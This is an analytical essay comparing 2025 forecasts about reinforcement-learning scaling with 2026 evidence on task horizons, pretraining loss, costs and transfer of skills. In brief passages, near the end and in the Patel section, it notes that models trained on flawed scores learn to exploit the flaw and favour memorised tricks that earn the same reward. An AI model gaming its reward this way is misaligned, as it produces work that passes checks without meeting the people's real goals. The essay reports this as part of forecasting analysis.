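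Updates may take more compute as a run goes on. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the last 150 updates took nearly as much compute as the first 200, so the average later update took up to a third more. Longer answers would explain this, but slower hardware or software could too.

The average score can also rise without progress on longer tasks. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning taught the models to consider more alternative moves and choose better among them, but they looked hardly any further ahead than before. They still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves.

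The steepness stayed constant between limits of 14,000 and 32,000 tokens, but both runs used the same maths problems. It might change in Alibaba's software training, where an average episode has 700,000 tokens and the model has to get more decisions right and read text from the environment.

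## What the argument predicted about the pace of AI progress, and what happened

In late 2025, several writers used the inefficiency of final rewards to forecast how AI would develop. Enough has happened since to test most of these forecasts, although it is often hard to tell how much of the progress came from reinforcement learning.

### The forecasts of 2025

Ord published his main forecast on 20 October 2025. He argued that companies had been able to increase reinforcement learning cheaply only because it started as a tiny part of training. If pretraining takes 1 unit of compute, each tenfold increase has this effect on the total:

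| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining by July 2025. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. He expected one more tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, and perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability, before further growth became too expensive. He also assumed that growth in pretraining had stalled. That left longer thinking as the main way to turn compute into better results, and users pay for longer thinking every time they run a model.

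Eleven days earlier, in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord had forecast that reinforcement learning would improve the skills that companies chose to train and do little for the rest. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that even their makers had not expected, because pretraining covers thousands of subjects at once. Ord expected far fewer such surprises from reinforcement learning, and cited the game-playing programs of the 2010s as a precedent. DeepMind found that training a program on one Atari game usually made it worse at learning another, and its superhuman Go program could not play noughts and crosses.

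Patel expected models' skills to stay uneven. He explained why models that win programming competitions still leave obvious bugs in ordinary code: a general method and a memorised trick earn the same final reward if both give the right answer. The model tries the trick more often, so training reinforces it until it replaces the general method. He expected good judgement to remain hard to train with checkable rewards, even on longer tasks.

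Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, disagreed with Ord about the pace. He expected the next thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning to bring at least as much benefit as the last one, mostly by letting models make use of longer thinking. Longer tasks are worth more, so customers would pay for the extra compute. Ord agreed that most of the benefit came from longer thinking. He said he did expect progress to slow, but his main claim was the narrower one that growth in compute would contribute less to progress than before.

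| Forecast | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap growth in reinforcement learning ends (Ord) | It takes half or more of training compute, and further gains from it become slow or expensive | Large gains continue to come from more of it |
| Gains come from longer thinking (Ord) | The best results need more and more compute per task | Models reach the same scores with fewer tokens |
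| New abilities are narrower (Ord) | Progress is concentrated in the skills that companies train | Untrained skills improve just as fast |
| Skills stay uneven (Patel) | Judgement lags behind checkable work | The gap closes |
| More training unlocks longer tasks (Kokotajlo) | Task lengths keep growing at the same rate or faster | Growth slows as reinforcement learning gets expensive |

### Task lengths kept growing

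METR, the evaluation organisation whose token budgets Ord used, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The figures for 2025 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and from a podcast interview with a METR researcher, AXRP's *47* (2026). The latest comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, as reported by Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*:

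| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

In early 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon was doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to about ten and a half hours by the time of the update. Growth to a 40-hour week instead implies a doubling every 3.7 months, close to the 3.6 months that Faisal reports. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026, gave about 3.5 months for models released since 2024. The faster rate therefore began before Ord's forecast and showed no sign of slowing in the following year.

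The estimated doubling time is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. The true value of a reported 40-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. METR also added much longer tasks in the 2026 update, so the first and last rows of the table are not strictly comparable.

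Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may explain part of the rapid growth in earlier years, but all the growth in the table was above 30 minutes.

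Kokotajlo predicted task lengths better than Ord, who expected a slowdown. Kokotajlo also named reinforcement learning as the cause, but the task lengths do not show that it was.

### Freelance work, mathematics and costs

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, in fields such as design, architecture and video, at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its previous model and GPT-6 Astra.

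Progress in mathematics was faster still. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder's December 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. This is consistent with Ord's argument about breadth, since he expected reinforcement learning to take models past human level in areas where companies apply it, as it had in Go. Mathematics is such an area because a proof checker can confirm a result. The breakthroughs are evidence of great depth in a trained skill, but they do not show whether that skill carries over to other work.

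Ord's forecast about costlier thinking is harder to judge. Epoch AI replied that the cost of reaching a given score falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. For example, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost was falling about 13-fold a year.

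A model that reaches the same score with far fewer tokens uses each token better, so progress did not come only from longer thinking. But the falling cost of an old result does not show what the newest results cost. Suppose the best model uses ten times as many tokens as last year's, at a tenth of the price per token. Its new abilities then cost as much per task as last year's did when they were new, and they still depend on longer thinking.

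A better test would check whether, on METR's tasks, the cost of running the best models is growing faster than the length of the tasks they can do. If it is, the gains will become unaffordable. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view to Ord's on this. Epoch AI accepts that new abilities can be expensive at first, but expects the expense to be temporary. If prices fell tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI adds that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do unusually well on benchmarks, so prices may fall more slowly for real work.

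### Pretraining sped up again

Ord's forecast rested partly on the premise that pretraining had stalled. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI base models, which measure how well each model predicts a fixed sample of the company's own code (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce the breakthroughs in mathematics. Since the loss is an average of −log p, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the typical probability of the correct token rose from 40% to 47%.

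Most of this fall was recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Ord's premise therefore described OpenAI fairly when he wrote, but it stopped being true within months. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. The steep improvement started with GPT-5.3, in February 2026.

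Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Recent models train on more code, which would especially improve their predictions of code. OpenAI also acknowledges that its sample is small, and it changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4. Mowshowitz doubts that such problems explain the curve. Ivanov's separate study of open models, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that losses on code, web text and other material rise and fall together. Anthropic's loss has also fallen, according to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Each company tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare only the rates of improvement.

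Better methods can lower loss without more compute. The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The steep part of the curve would then be a one-time catch-up. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the AI educator Raschka (2026) would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. Such a plot would help separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods.

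### Separating the causes

Some of the clearest evidence for reinforcement learning comes from models with nearly the same pretraining loss. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, compared several of them on a capability index called AECI. The figures appear in a Japanese report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026):

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
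| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although its base model was barely better. GPT-4.5, which had a better base model but no reasoning training, gained only 10. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. But o3's answers are also far longer than GPT-4o's, and o3 could not have used that length well without reinforcement learning, so the effects of training and answer length are hard to separate.

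Ivanov estimated the split for 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts Epoch AI's capability index from the base model's loss and the release date. With the loss held fixed, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) took place without better base models.

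Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of that 52%. The rest includes longer thinking, supervised fine-tuning and training on the answers of stronger models, which is common among open models. The formula also adds the two effects together, although the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues suggested that a better base model makes reinforcement learning more productive. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

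GPT-4.5 gained 10 points over GPT-4o from a fall of 0.028 in loss. At that rate, the fall of about 0.12 between February and November 2026 should have added around 40 points. But Epoch AI's index stayed on its earlier trend of 16.6 points a year, which gives about 12 points in nine months. METR suggests that capability scores may not track loss because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this explanation as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note.

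The overall score could also have stayed on trend if gains from reinforcement learning were shrinking while base models improved quickly, which would favour Ord. The score alone cannot show whether this happened. One comparison of GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o is also a weak basis for an exchange rate.

Different companies also sped up at different times. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of progress on the index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with AI research. Nostalgebraist asks whether it could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. If so, each company gets the increase once, and it doesn't imply another doubling.

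More compute explains less of the progress than one might expect. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer. Ord had estimated that pretraining a model from the o3 period took about 10²⁵ operations. If Anthropic's earlier models were of similar size, training compute per model therefore grew less than tenfold in most cases. Better algorithms and data must have contributed a good deal, although finding them also takes compute, which the figure for a single training run doesn't include.

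If McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning, it also suggests that Anthropic did not increase this training far beyond the level where Ord expected it to become expensive. Ord could then be right that reinforcement learning can grow inexpensively only up to a limit, but wrong that this limit would slow progress much.

Another likely cause is better and more varied training environments (tasks with a way of checking the result), which Epoch AI stressed in its reply to Ord. In an interview about GPT-5.5, The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois gives similar reasons for the sudden sense of progress, including reinforcement learning on real-world work, the use of AI inside the company, and greater reliability from lower error rates per step.

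### Why public data rarely isolate reinforcement learning

A clean test would compare copies of one base model trained with different amounts of reinforcement learning, using the same limit on tokens per answer. Academic researchers can do this with small models. But the leading companies usually publish only the finished model, and between two releases they may change the base model, the training problems, the algorithm and the length of answers.

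Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other at the start of the reasoning era. Scores plotted by release date rise faster after that point, but any of these changes, or their combination, could have caused the faster rise.

Figures for reinforcement learning compute as a share of pretraining compute are also scarce, apart from 3.75% for DeepSeek's R1-Zero and roughly 100% for Grok 4. Ord's shares of 1% for o1 and 10% for o3 are only illustrative. A company could settle much of the dispute over his first forecast by publishing these shares for its 2026 models, and their scores before and after the last tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

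### Does training on mathematics and code carry over?

Epoch AI's search for an acceleration offers some support for Ord's view that gains are narrow. One of the four measures it examined, an index based on a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't allow outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If practice on ordinary programming carried over easily, scores should have risen faster anyway. However, this is only one test, and a model that benefits from many attempts and tools would gain less on it even if its underlying skill had improved.

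Patel's forecast about judgement has held up so far. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added open-ended tasks to the usual ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks lack an automatic check, so companies cannot easily train on them.

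Some skill may still carry over despite a low score. Judgement may be improving steadily from a low level, and METR will need several rounds of results on the same tasks to find out. It would also help to know whether the gap in performance between checkable and open-ended work is growing or shrinking.

Programming shows the same unevenness within a single field. In March 2026, METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the recent agents' code changes that had passed the automatic tests of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. METR's *Notes* warns that such benchmark scores can exaggerate how useful agents are when they get no human feedback. A test suite checks whether the program works, while a maintainer also cares whether others can read and extend it. This is close to Patel's example of models that do well in competitions but badly in a shared codebase. With feedback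 from the maintainers, though, the agents might have fixed many of the rejected changes.

The Remote Labor Index is the strongest evidence against the view that AI progress is confined to a few checkable subjects. It includes freelance projects in design and video, which are very different from competition mathematics, and people judge the results. Scores rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months.

Skills learned from mathematics and code, such as planning and checking one's own work, may have carried over to other projects and caused the rise. Alternatively, companies may have trained directly on similar projects. Epoch AI reports that much of the effort since o3 has gone into applying reinforcement learning to new fields. Ord's argument depends on which explanation is right, because he predicted that broad ability would require broad training. If companies have to build training environments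 for every field, progress will depend on how fast they can build them, and it will be slow wherever nobody knows how to score the work.

Better base models also make it harder to tell whether reinforcement learning on one subject improves performance on others. Pretraining improves performance on many subjects at once, so its recovery in 2026 could have produced broad gains even if those from reinforcement learning remained narrow. To test for transfer, researchers would have to hold the base model constant, apply reinforcement learning only to mathematics and code, and measure progress on unrelated work.

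### What follows if long tasks keep a single final reward

Suppose companies train agents on projects that take people weeks, and grade each attempt only once, as right or wrong, at the end. If token counts grow in proportion to human working time, episodes become about ten times as long each year under METR's trend. The same number of tokens then yields only a tenth as many grades. If most of the added tokens do not affect the result, the extra noise means that an equally accurate update takes about 100 times as much compute. Longer episodes also allow fewer updates per month, however much a company spends.

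The falling cost of reaching a given score will offset some of this, but probably not all. Much of that fall comes from small models matching older, larger ones, whereas a company that wants a new record trains its most capable model.

Training directly on such projects would therefore add little, and progress on long tasks would have to come from elsewhere, though it need not be slow. If a task fails at the first uncorrected mistake, going from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to 40 hours requires about a seventeenfold reduction in mistakes per hour. A model can learn this reliability on shorter tasks or gain it from a better base model. The growth in task lengths up to November 2026 did not require companies to train on week-long tasks.

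The uncertain point is how long this can continue. The table extends the two doubling times from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026:

| Task length for a person | One doubling every 3.6 months | One doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month, 170 hours | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| One year, 2,000 hours | mid-2028 | early 2030 |

If single rewards on long tasks become the limiting factor, growth could return to roughly the slower rate. The slowdown should appear first in work that has no good short version, such as choosing a research direction whose value becomes clear only months later. Growth in ordinary software could stay at the faster rate for longer, because tests can check a project's many small parts.

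If companies can score the intermediate results of long projects, or train models on error messages and expert comments along the way, a longer episode provides more information as well as using more compute. Ord's reason for expecting a slowdown would then be much weaker. The pace of progress would depend more on whether those signals are accurate, since a model trained on a flawed score learns to exploit the flaw. Long episodes would still take time to generate, which would limit the number of updates per month.

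The answer also matters for proposals to slow AI down. Pachocki suggests that companies agree on limits to pretraining loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. Ivanov estimates that such a limit would at most halve the rate of progress, because the other half does not need a better base model. Kaplan warns that the limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. If final rewards teach models little on long tasks, progress from reinforcement learning would eventually slow, and the limit would have more effect than Ivanov estimates. The limit would have less effect than he estimates if companies find richer training signals.
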